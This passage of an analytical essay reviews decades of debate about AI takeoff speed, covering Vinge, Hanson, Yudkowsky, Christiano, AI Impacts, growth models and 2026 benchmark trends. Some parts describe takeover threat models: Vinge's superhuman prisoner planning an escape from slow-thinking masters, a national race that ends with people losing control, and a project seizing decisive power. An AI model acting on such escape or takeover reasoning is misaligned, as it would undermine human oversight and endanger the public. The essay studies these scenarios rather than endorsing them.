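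He considered the middle case realistic. Ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985, and he expected them to cost 100 million forty years later. Spending 10 million dollars a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 years. He didn't believe in a literal infinity because, he wrote, when one occurs in science it usually means that the equations fail near that point. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

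Even this smaller claim needs the equations to hold almost to the end, because N passes 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite. By then computing has to be more than 8,000 times cheaper than at the start. At the rate Solomonoff saw, it would have become about seven times cheaper in 11 years. He knew this was the weak point. The price had kept falling because engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and transistors with integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith, based on the past, that technologies nobody had discovered yet would keep it falling.

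The chip industry's record is hard to reconcile with his second equation. Under that equation, the industry's eighteenfold increase in research effort should have made chips improve about eighteen times as fast, but they only kept improving at the old pace. An equation that assumes smaller returns to research can still produce runaway growth, but the growth takes longer to arrive.

### The argument from clock speed

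Yudkowsky's series and Solomonoff's model both start with machines that work at roughly human speed. Many transhumanists thought a machine mind would be far faster than that from the start. An ordinary computer chip in 2003 ran at two or three billion cycles a second, at least ten million times as fast as a neuron.

Vinge used a smaller figure to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner would live through a year every 32 seconds of the masters' time, and so would have more than a century to plan an escape in a single hour.

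The ratio of clock speeds overstates the advantage, though. One cycle of a chip does much less than one step of a brain, in which tens of billions of neurons work at once. If a computer has just enough power to simulate a brain, the simulated person thinks at ordinary speed, however fast the clock runs. Making that person think a million times faster would take at least a million times as much hardware, or a much more efficient program. The clock therefore sets an upper limit on how fast such a mind could think, and the first one might think far more slowly.

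Vinge also used an analogy to explain why faster minds would mean faster progress. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, in which changes are tested in the real world. People can test changes in their heads, and they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Vinge thought that machines running the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals.

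Yudkowsky expected a far shorter transition. In his contribution to the 1998 debate, he wrote that a first, slower stage, in which somewhat enhanced minds disrupt society, might last a generation. He wrote that the last stage, in which software repeatedly rewrites itself, could take a fraction of a second. In September he gave a wider range, estimating that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after the creation of an AI with superhuman scientific ability. He thought that he and a Manhattan Project could build such an AI within five years, given a computer as powerful as the brain.

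The difference in speed between chips and neurons isn't enough to justify the estimate that an AI could rise from below the human level to far above it in a fraction of a second. A fast desktop chip of 1998 went through about 200 million cycles in half a second, and a neuron firing 200 times a second would take about twelve days to fire that many times. So even if we count a cycle as equal to a firing, the AI would have to make that rise with the equivalent of twelve days of thought. Adding more chips would let it do more things at once but wouldn't lengthen its longest chain of reasoning. The estimate makes sense only if each rewrite takes very little thought and makes the program much more intelligent.

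### Hanson asks Vinge to defend his timing

By the time the open discussion began on the Extropians list, Vinge had mostly convinced Hanson that he didn't literally mean the future would be unknowable, so on 7 September 1998 Hanson turned to what he considered the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of improving technology might produce superhuman minds and a world we can hardly imagine. Vinge's view was radical because he expected these minds within decades and thought they would probably transform the world within a few years of appearing.

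Clock speed alone doesn't close this gap, because a mind that runs a million times faster than ours would still need a thousand years to do thinking that would take us a billion.

Hanson quoted the analogy with natural selection, asked others how they understood it, and said he took it to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He saw two problems with that claim. Progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computers had become vastly faster without much change in the rate of progress.

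I find the second problem more serious than the first. The first shows that progress can speed up for other reasons, such as a growing population, but faster minds could also speed it up. The second is evidence that faster calculation achieves little while people still do most of the thinking, though it is weaker evidence about computers that do the thinking themselves.

Finney replied the same day, suggesting that simulations might make little difference until they passed some threshold, and that in 1998 computers still added very little to humanity's total brainpower. If computers came to exceed that brainpower by thousands and then millions of times, and their methods were as good as ours, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson answered that total computing power, growing at its current rate, would then double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure this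 was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Vinge gave his only reason for expecting a "superfast" transition before the open discussion began, when he referred back to the same analogy in his written reply to More. He added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. In a longer message to the list on 16 September, he wrote that if he were betting, which would be "really foolish", he would rank a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, but he didn't say why it would be fast.

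Hanson gave up the same morning, in a reply that began "O.K. Uncle". He wrote that he had been wrong to think Vinge had an analysis specific enough to sustain a debate. Hanson said Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would come and how fast things would change afterwards, but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them".

This was a little unfair to Vinge, who had never promised a dialogue. Shortly before the discussion, Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, had passed on Vinge's warning that teaching might make him slow or brief. On 11 September Hanson had also quoted Yudkowsky's view that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate until somebody turned it into a specific model. Still, Hanson's question was reasonable. Vinge's analogy shows that a new way of testing ideas once sped up adaptation enormously, but not how much the next one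 would. Vinge wrote to the list again on 19 September to defend the word "singularity" against the alternative "horizon".

### Very fast insects

Vinge gave the best-known reason why speed might not be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight. He distinguished weak superhumanity, which is only faster than a human mind, from strong superhumanity. He found it hard to say precisely how the strong kind would differ, but the difference seemed profound to him. He thought too many speculations about superintelligence were only about the weak kind.

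Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators in 1998, applied the same point to hardware. If we can now simulate a small insect, he wrote, then having a million times the memory and a million times the speed in forty years would only give us "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would require better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent unless programs could evolve them automatically. Evolving them could also be slow, because a program that controls a spaceship or a nuclear power plant can't go through thousands of generations of trial and error in the real world.

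Vinge accepted that weak superhumanity had limits. In his message of 16 September, he wrote that uploads (human minds copied into computers) would not become much greater within themselves if they only ran faster and faster, although outsiders would still see something superhuman.

But the dog and the insects show only that running a mind faster can't give it an ability it lacks altogether. People can already do research and design chips. A thousand years of human thinking has produced many new insights, and a faster human mind could presumably have reached them sooner. So Yudkowsky's series doesn't require a better kind of mind, at least as long as people could eventually have designed the next chip themselves.

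The two kinds may also be less distinct than Vinge's terms suggest. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that two experts in one head are better than two in the same room. Scientists share their ideas mostly through speech, which is slow and leaves out whatever they can't put into words, while the parts of one large machine could share everything. He therefore expected a machine with n times the processing capacity to be much more than n times as productive, which would make his own estimate of the hardware needed too high.

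### Waiting for the rest of the world

Max More agreed that a human-level machine could easily be sped up, but he doubted that it would get much done alone. It would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower minds to cooperate. A few such machines would make little difference to the world. Millions of them working together might bring rapid improvements, but they too would need money, partners and time to turn ideas into physical things. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the technology.

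For a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, a one-hour experiment would seem to last 114 years. The forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* works out that such a mind would wait a subjective day or two to reach a distant website, and that the fastest connections of the time would seem as slow as old modems. It could hold a conversation only with minds in the same building.

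We can add this kind of waiting to Yudkowsky's series by assuming that 21 months of the first two-year round are thinking and the other three go into building the new chips, a step that can't be shortened. The thinking time still halves with each round, so the rounds last 24 months, 13.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, approaching three months but never reaching it. Computing speed grows a thousandfold in six years instead of four, then doubles about every three months. The fixed delay makes growth exponential, so speed never becomes infinite, and the length of the delay alone determines the eventual growth rate.

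Yudkowsky's answer to this was "fast infrastructures", by which he meant mainly the molecular machines that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, which would build things atom by atom at great speed. He admitted he had only a good amateur's grasp of the subject and was taking Drexler's word for it. Vinge thought superhuman minds would soon have an infrastructure of their own. He also expected new technology to be so much better and so easy to install that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. If they were right, the three months in the example might become three hours. But the speed of the transition would then depend on a manufacturing technology that nobody has built, as well as on the AI.

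Yudkowsky applied his figure of a fraction of a second to software because changing software doesn't require a factory. But whoever improves an AI still has to find out whether a change has helped, and with today's systems that often means training a model and waiting for the results.

People would also have to absorb the results. Solomonoff asked what it would be like to have a scientific community a hundred times larger than ours. He imagined relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers, computers and other novelties of the previous century all arriving in a single year. He thought a person might need years to understand any one of them.

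### What happens when only part of the work speeds up

Thorstad's example of an algorithm held back by the part that can't be improved follows a general formula, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose that a research project takes ten weeks. The researchers spend seven of them writing code and analysing results, and three waiting for training runs. An AI then does the seven weeks' work 50 times as fast, in about one day. The project now takes 3.14 weeks, so research as a whole is about 3.2 times as fast. If the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take three weeks, and the overall speed-up would rise only to 3.3.

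Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between the speedup on a single task and the pace of overall progress. The company gives its models code that trains a small AI model and measures how much faster they can make the code run. They made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But in September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI.

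These results are consistent with each other. The first measures how fast a piece of code runs after a model has worked on it, not how fast research goes. Such code is also unusually easy for a model to improve, because the model can time each attempt and immediately try again. By Amdahl's formula, an AI that did half of all the work instantly would only double the overall pace. The same reasoning may explain how Anthropic's engineers could report working four times as fast while the company as a whole did not double its pace, although the engineers may also have overestimated their gains.

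### Whether more thinking can replace more computing power

Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the job the same way. When one input becomes abundant, they usually rearrange the work to use more of it. If thinking took almost no time, researchers might plan each experiment far more carefully and learn as much from fewer experiments, which would shorten the waiting time too.

Economists measure this kind of flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% cheaper relative to computing power, companies increase the number of researchers per unit of computing power by roughly σ%. The table shows what this implies when research labour grows and computing power stays fixed, assuming a standard formula in which the two matter equally at the start.

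| Research labour | Output if σ = ½ | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times as much | 2.0 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can at most double output in this example, however many are added. Output has no ceiling when σ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the computing power and research staff of leading AI companies, and got opposite answers from two specifications. The first uses the total computing power available for research. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies have bought far more of it per researcher, so the two look like good substitutes. The second is based on the assumption that researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models have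 grown so much that each experiment has become more expensive, even though each calculation has become cheaper. The companies did not respond by replacing experiments with people, so the estimate of σ is far below 1, and labour and computing power look like strong complements.

The disagreement is therefore about what counts as a useful experiment. If a discovery made on a small model usually works on a large one, the first specification is closer to the truth, and a million fast AI researchers could make a lot of progress with the computers they already have. If it usually doesn't, they would spend most of their time waiting for large training runs. The historical data aren't enough to settle this, because they come from only a few companies over a few years, when staff, computing power and model size all grew together. Research labour was also scarce and expensive then. If it became practically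 unlimited, companies could put far more effort into learning to predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, and σ might then change.

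## Sudden jump or steady acceleration

Writers who disagreed about whether the change would be sudden often had different changes in mind. Suppose a company trains a model far more capable than any before it. That is a jump in capability. If its rivals need years to catch up, the company also has a sudden lead. If the model is running factories, laboratories and armies within weeks, the effects on the world are sudden too. But rivals might match the model a month later, or businesses might need ten years to rearrange their work around it. A project could also build a commanding lead through many small improvements, without a jump in capability.

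### Hard and soft takeoff

In 1993 Vinge wrote that the Singularity would probably happen faster than any previous technical revolution, and that its trigger might surprise even the people responsible. He imagined a researcher protesting that all the earlier models had been catatonic and the team had only been adjusting some parameters.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge left open how fast the transition to superhuman control would be. A hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours, or two to three weeks. His example was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which engineered cells become intelligent. A soft takeoff would take decades, perhaps more than a century, and he referred readers to Moravec's book *Robot* for a description.

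Vinge thought the difference between a soft and a hard takeoff might decide whether planning was any use. A soft takeoff would leave people time to experiment and correct their mistakes. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche, which a small push can start but nobody can steer afterwards. Even someone who could choose the first push, he thought, might not know which push was right. In the worst version he could think of, two nations race for superhuman power through separate "manhattan projects". The last few hours of the race contain the equivalent of decades of human espionage, and people lose control to something with very destructive goals.

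Vinge's definitions are about control, so they describe effects on the world and don't specify how the capability arose. They also leave a wide gap between hard and soft, which includes a transition that takes three years. Bostrom later filled this gap in *Superintelligence* with a "moderate" takeoff of months or years, and much of the argument since has been about transitions of that length.

Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff because he thought a self-improving program would cross the threshold at which each improvement leads, on average, to more than one other. But crossing that threshold doesn't by itself cause a sudden jump. If each improvement leads to 0.99 others, one improvement leads to a chain of a hundred in total before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.01 others, the process never dies out, but after a hundred rounds, a round produces only 2.7 times as many improvements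 as the first. A program that barely crossed the threshold would look much like one that barely missed it, unless the rounds were very short or the program went well past the threshold at once, both of which Yudkowsky expected.

### More's surge

In the 1998 debate, Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that human-level machines would quickly become much more intelligent. He also argued that even if superintelligence appeared discontinuously, its effects on the world would be continuous. He thought computer scientists found it easier than economists to believe that superintelligence would overturn all the rules overnight.

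According to More, the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. A handful would hardly affect world economic growth, because they would depend on money and slower partners, just as machines that were only faster than people would. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from a closer union of people and machines. This could spread quickly, but it would speed up the existing economy without replacing it.

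The argument about partners is good, but the argument about numbers is weaker for software, because a company that has one superintelligent program can run as many copies as it can find computers for. A handful could become thousands within days. The copies would still have to wait for deliveries, permits and customers.

### Smart's shrinking eras

Kurzweil and Smart expected enormous change without any break in the underlying trend. Smart presented an elaborate version of this view on 20 May 2003 to about thirty people in the lounge of a Stanford student residence. Peter Chou, who attended, reports in his published notes, *Understanding the Singularity* (Chou, 2003), that Smart called his "developmental spiral" the coolest thing he would tell them that night, and something their professors would not tell them.

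The spiral is a list of ages, each shorter than the one before. It starts with the first members of the genus *Homo* two million years ago. Modern humans followed 100,000 years ago, tribal culture 25,000 years ago, agriculture 7,000, empires 3,000, and organised religion and prescientific inquiry 1,500. Smart divided the later ages into technological cycles, each ten years shorter than the last.

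| Age | Length in years | Cycles within it, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 380 | 110, 100, 90, 80 |
| Industrial | 180 | 70, 60, 50 |
| Information | 70 | 40, 30 |
| Symbiotic | 30 | 20, 10 |
| Autonomy | 10 | 5, 2, 1 |

Smart didn't think this was a coincidence. He distinguished evolution, which is random, from development, which follows a predictable path. Identical twins, for example, develop the same body plan but have different thumbprints. He believed technology as a whole was developing in this sense, even if nobody could predict the details. Other kinds of growth level off because they run short of resources or meet competitors. He thought computation was the exception, because each generation of computers needs less space, time, matter and energy for the same work.

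The numbers are less regular than they look. Chou's notes date the Scientific Age from 1500 to 1770, which is 270 years. Getting 380 requires starting in 1390 and including a "Final Pre-Scientific Revolution". The cycles also can't lead to a singularity by themselves. Infinitely many rounds of Yudkowsky's halving series fit into four years, but cycles that shrink by ten years each time run out, because the eleventh lasts ten years and the twelfth would last none. Smart extended the series by switching to cycles of five, two and one years. Only eight of the first eleven cycles were over when he gave the lecture. The other three were predictions from the pattern, so they can't count as evidence for it.

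The physicist Theodore Modis had tried to address the problem of choosing milestones in a 2002 paper. He combined thirteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe so that the result wouldn't depend on one person's selection. He then fitted two curves to the same dates, an exponential that implied continued acceleration and an S-shaped curve that implied its end. He preferred the S-shaped curve and concluded that the pace of change had already reached its maximum and would decline from then on.

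A simpler reason to distrust such lists is that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so the gaps between milestones tend to shrink towards the date when someone draws up the list. A historian in 1900 with the same habits would have found history accelerating towards 1900. Alexander Chislenko also argued in the 1998 debate that futurists had first plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for whatever was growing fastest, until that growth slowed and they moved on to something else.

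A single measured quantity avoids much of this difficulty, and Smart had an example. In 1977, when scientists had worked out the three-dimensional structures of 23 proteins, the chemist Richard Dickerson fitted a formula to the count. The formula predicted 12,066 structures by late March 2001, and the actual number was 12,123. This shows that some technical trends stay regular for decades, but not how many do, because Smart could pick this one after the prediction had succeeded.

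The transition on Smart's smooth curve could still feel abrupt. Through its Accelerating Change conference, his foundation told newcomers that the machines' self-improvement would eventually become "effectively instantaneous" from a human perspective. He therefore agreed with Vinge about much of what people would experience, but disagreed about whether they could foresee it.

### Hanson's growth modes

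Hanson, who had pressed Vinge hard to defend his timing, soon had his own reason to expect a dramatic change. On 11 September 1998, in the middle of that discussion, he finished the first version of a paper on the growth of the world economy since prehistoric times. He revised it in March 2000 and told the Extropians list that in it he basically predicted "a 'singularity' in the next century". The message's subject line, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), suggests that he saw the irony.

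In the paper itself, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Within a period, output doubles at regular intervals. To join an old mode with output x to a new one with output y, he used the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where C is total output. If a is 1, the two economies just add up. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The table shows his best fit, with the growth of animal brains as a stand-in for whatever came before human economies.

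| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 |

The parameter *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which means a sharp transition. Hanson found this reasonable, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For the change to industry, *a* was only 0.094, which means a gradual transition. Better industry helped farming and better farming freed workers for industry, so the two grew together. The gradual transition also explains why the date for industry is so late. The world economy of 2000 was doubling about every 15 years, and in the model it was still approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years.

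If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6%, for instance from 5% to 5.3%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040. The growth rate rises over a few years in this model, without a sudden jump in output. When Hanson revised the paper again in December 2000, he thought the pattern only "weakly" suggested such a mode within the next century.

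Hanson also tested the method using only data up to 1900. It estimated the new doubling time almost perfectly, at 6.4 years, but put the full arrival of industry around 2060. It therefore predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. Hanson concluded that the model was better at estimating how fast a new mode would grow than when it would arrive.

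Even this seems too confident about the growth rate. The forecast depends on three speed-ups, one of which is in the size of animal brains rather than in output. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. For later periods he used figures from the economist Brad De Long, who had also calculated most early output from population because no records of it exist. The result also depends on the form of the model. When Hanson used a simple sum of four exponentials, the fit was almost as good, but the next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years.

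A single smooth curve might explain the same history. The economist Michael Kremer had argued that more people have more ideas and that better technology then supports more people, so growth accelerates continuously, with no separate modes. Hanson found that the best curve of this type missed the data by 10% on average, compared with less than 2% for his own models, and implied infinite output in 2004. But his models had more adjustable parameters, which always improves a fit. *A note on historical economic growth*, a much later essay, still calls his paper the main attempt its author knows of to ask whether an even faster mode might follow.

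### Could one project outrun the world?

An economy that doubles every two weeks could still contain thousands of competing companies. In the 1998 debate, Sandberg considered what would let a technology give its first owner practically unlimited power. Other technologies, including simple measures such as hiding, would have to be unable to stop it. The owner would need to be far enough ahead to prevent rival projects, able to detect them, and willing to act even if desperate opponents might strike back. Nuclear weapons had not met these conditions, and he thought superintelligence probably wouldn't either, because prototypes and competitors would exist before it worked well. He also asked how small a group could be and still develop technology indefinitely, and guessed somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

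Whether to expect a sudden jump or a steady acceleration became the main issue in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it for weeks on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI very quickly improving its own abilities.

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He then pointed out that Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They had an enormous head start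 with the most powerful invention of the century, but they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive, even at improving their own tools. Hanson argued that this was because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a contest pulls ahead. The lead grows if early victories help with later ones, or if success depends on a few crucial design choices instead of many small ones. It shrinks if competitors buy from one another, share standards or can copy what works. He thought the earliest form of life had wiped out all its rivals, while farming and industry had spread much more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily.

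Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added another condition, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He focused mostly on this and on cumulative advantage, and thought they explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the new condition, and didn't see why an AI should benefit more from earlier victories than a team of people with tools.

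Yudkowsky had given his underlying reason in June 2008, when he applied his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement to the history of life. He argued that biologists and historians organise their subjects around the few inventions, such as sex and writing, that slightly improved the process of improvement itself. An AI that fully understood its own design could change all of it. A weak AI would get no further than a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, but the historical curves would be useless for predicting the progress of a strong enough one. He was willing to use those curves for smaller inventions. If drugs began to raise everyone's IQ by five points at a time, he could believe that the economy would double about every seven years.

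Hanson answered that this theory's predictions about the past looked wrong. If changes in the process of improvement matter most, the arrival of human culture should have increased growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases seemed to be of similar size. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Perhaps two of the five main events in the early fossil record fitted Yudkowsky's theory.

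These are good objections to Yudkowsky's reading of history, and they mean he couldn't use history to support his claim about AI. But they don't refute the claim, because he expected AI to differ from everything before it. Hanson also noticed that Yudkowsky had so far explained only why growth might be fast, not why it would stay inside one project.

The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage a project gets from a given head start. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 19% ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is more than 8,000 times ahead and may be able to stop the other project. Whether fast growth leads to a single winner therefore depends on how quickly capability doubles compared with how quickly rivals can copy what works. If rivals need only a few days, they would stay close behind even if capability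 doubled every week.

### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the dispute a test that people could apply to economic data. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins.

He expected a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse version of something is usually easier to build, and a somewhat worse version of a superhuman AI would already be extremely useful. It would also improve itself, just less quickly. So the world would be changing very fast before the most powerful systems existed. On this view, AI affects the world sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

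The best counterargument Christiano knew came from evolution. Chimpanzees are closely related to us, but their technology has never gone beyond simple tools such as sticks and stones. If AI develops similarly, the version just before the decisive one may be nearly useless. Christiano replied that chimpanzees were never selected for being good at science, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI useful. This is persuasive for commercial products, but less so if the missing ability is one that nobody knows how to measure until a system has it.

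By this test, a fast takeoff would have little precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for doublings that had no earlier doubling at least a quarter as fast. He found a clear case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify, because growth had already been speeding up for centuries. The early estimates are too poor to support much more than this.

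"Slow" is a misleading label for what the test measures. In the growth equation with an exponent of k = 2, each doubling takes half the time that remains before output becomes infinite. Eight years before that point, output begins a doubling that takes four years, followed by one that takes two years and one that takes a single year. This counts as a slow takeoff because the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins, even though output becomes infinite just four years after the four-year doubling ends. Under this equation, a takeoff is fast only if k is greater than 3.

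A takeoff can also count as fast under this test when the technology has improved steadily. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of output and its contribution quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output grows by 3.3% in the first year, 4% in the second, 7% in the third, 19% in the fourth, 58% in the fifth and 142% in the sixth. A one-year doubling begins before the first four-year doubling is complete. The AI sector grows at the same rate throughout, and total growth jumps only because the sector was at first too small to affect it noticeably.

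The test measures effects on the world, so it doesn't show whether capability jumped. It may also come too late to show whether one project took a decisive lead, since a project could gain control of important computers or weapons before it had sold enough to affect world output.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts (2015) also collected cases in which a technology had suddenly moved far beyond its trend, to learn how likely such a jump might be for AI. The researchers began the project in February 2015 and last updated it in March 2021. They measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If the record length for a bridge had been growing by one metre a year and a new bridge beat it by 120 metres, that would be a jump of 120 years.

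AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists 21 case studies covering 38 trends, 20 of which had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. It called a jump "robust" if it was a clear departure from the earlier trend rather than possibly the result of gaps in the records. There were 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large, from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Grace's (2020) summary of the work, *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of these ten as having contributed more to some measure than another century of the old trend would have.

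About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but that doesn't mean a third of technologies behave this way, because the researchers mostly looked at cases people had suggested for seeming discontinuous. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate survey of 50 technologies, 12 of which appeared to have a big discontinuity. Its author guessed that a closer look would confirm about a third of those by AI Impacts' standard, which would leave four of the 50, or 8%.

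Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but they do happen. They don't always matter much, since a record can jump on one measure while the technology's usefulness barely changes. Nuclear weapons are the major exception, as Christiano accepted. They multiplied the power of explosives almost at once, but the United States' lead was temporary because the Soviet Union had its own within about four years. This gives some support to Sandberg's doubts about dominant technologies.

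### What the recent trends show

Writers in 2003 had few measurements of machine intelligence, so they based their arguments on data about computer chips and economies. Researchers now track the abilities of AI systems directly. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with roughly 8 points a year before, which is about 90% faster.

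This change of slope alone doesn't support either side. People who expect steady acceleration can attribute it to a new training method taking over from an old one, as Kurzweil thought would happen repeatedly, while people who expect a runaway can attribute it to AI starting to speed up its own development. More money, researchers and computers could also have caused it.

The trend since the change is more informative, because a runaway should make the line steeper and steeper, and it has stayed nearly straight. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. A single bend followed by a straight line looks more like a very small version of one of Hanson's changes of mode than like an explosion. But two years is a short time, and a point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at 160 as at 130.

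METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for them. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, this horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The shorter doubling time fits the bend in Epoch's index. METR can't tell whether the doubling time has continued to shrink, because its present tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so this measure would not have shown a jump in capability that spring.

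Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve, look much more like a jump, but the odds of success rose at a very fast and fairly even rate. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026, 30.2% in late July and 62.7% on 3 September. Scores on such a test have a floor and a ceiling, so steady progress produces a steep climb in the middle. The odds, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, have no ceiling. They grew about 86-fold between March and late July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, which is roughly a tripling every month in both periods. Three scores are too few to be sure that the rise was even.

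Scores also depend on the surrounding software. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set of supporting tools and 99.9% on the same day with another, which included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score in July, and OpenAI had doubled it within six weeks. Hanson would have expected the lead to change hands this quickly, rather than one project outrunning the rest, at least while progress is at its present speed.

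In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper on whether an intelligence explosion has begun. The Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to some of the paper's tentative extrapolations.

A rough calculation from METR's figures shows how much such a date depends on the doubling time. If the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every 196 days, it will reach about 290 hours by mid-2028, or seven weeks of full-time work. If it doubles every 89 days, it will reach nearly 10,000 hours, or almost five years of work. Both figures extrapolate steady exponential growth, with no jump or further acceleration.

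## Why the future after superintelligence was called unpredictable

Anyone who extrapolates a doubling time assumes that whatever drove progress in the past will keep driving it. Vinge expected superhuman minds to replace people in that role, and he thought forecasts would then fail. Sandberg called the date of that failure the prediction horizon. Its proponents relied on three separate arguments, which support rather different conclusions.

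### The novelist, the broken model and the goldfish

Vinge met the problem early in his writing career. His story "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee with human intelligence. He wanted to follow it with a story about the first human to receive the same treatment. As Vinge later told it, *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, replied that nobody could write that story.

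To decide what a character does in a difficult situation, an author has to work out the clever thing to do. An author who can do this is as clever as the character, at least in that situation. So authors cannot write the decisions of characters cleverer than themselves, and a forecaster trying to predict what a superintelligence will do has the same difficulty.

Novelists can get around this by spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second or, in a crime novel, by knowing who the murderer is before the detective does. These methods work for a mind that is only faster than ours, but not for one with ideas the author could never have had, which is what Vinge meant by strong superhumanity. Even then, the author can report that the character succeeded without explaining how. So although we can't reproduce a superior mind's reasoning, the argument doesn't show that we can't foresee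 what that reasoning will achieve.

The argument from models is more about statistics than cleverness. Vinge described the Singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Suppose an economist fits a curve to the number of scientists and the number of inventions over the past century. The curve fits partly because all the scientists were human, needed about twenty-five years of upbringing and education, and thought at about the same speed. If programs start to do the inventing, those conditions will no longer hold, and there will be no reason to trust the curve's predictions.

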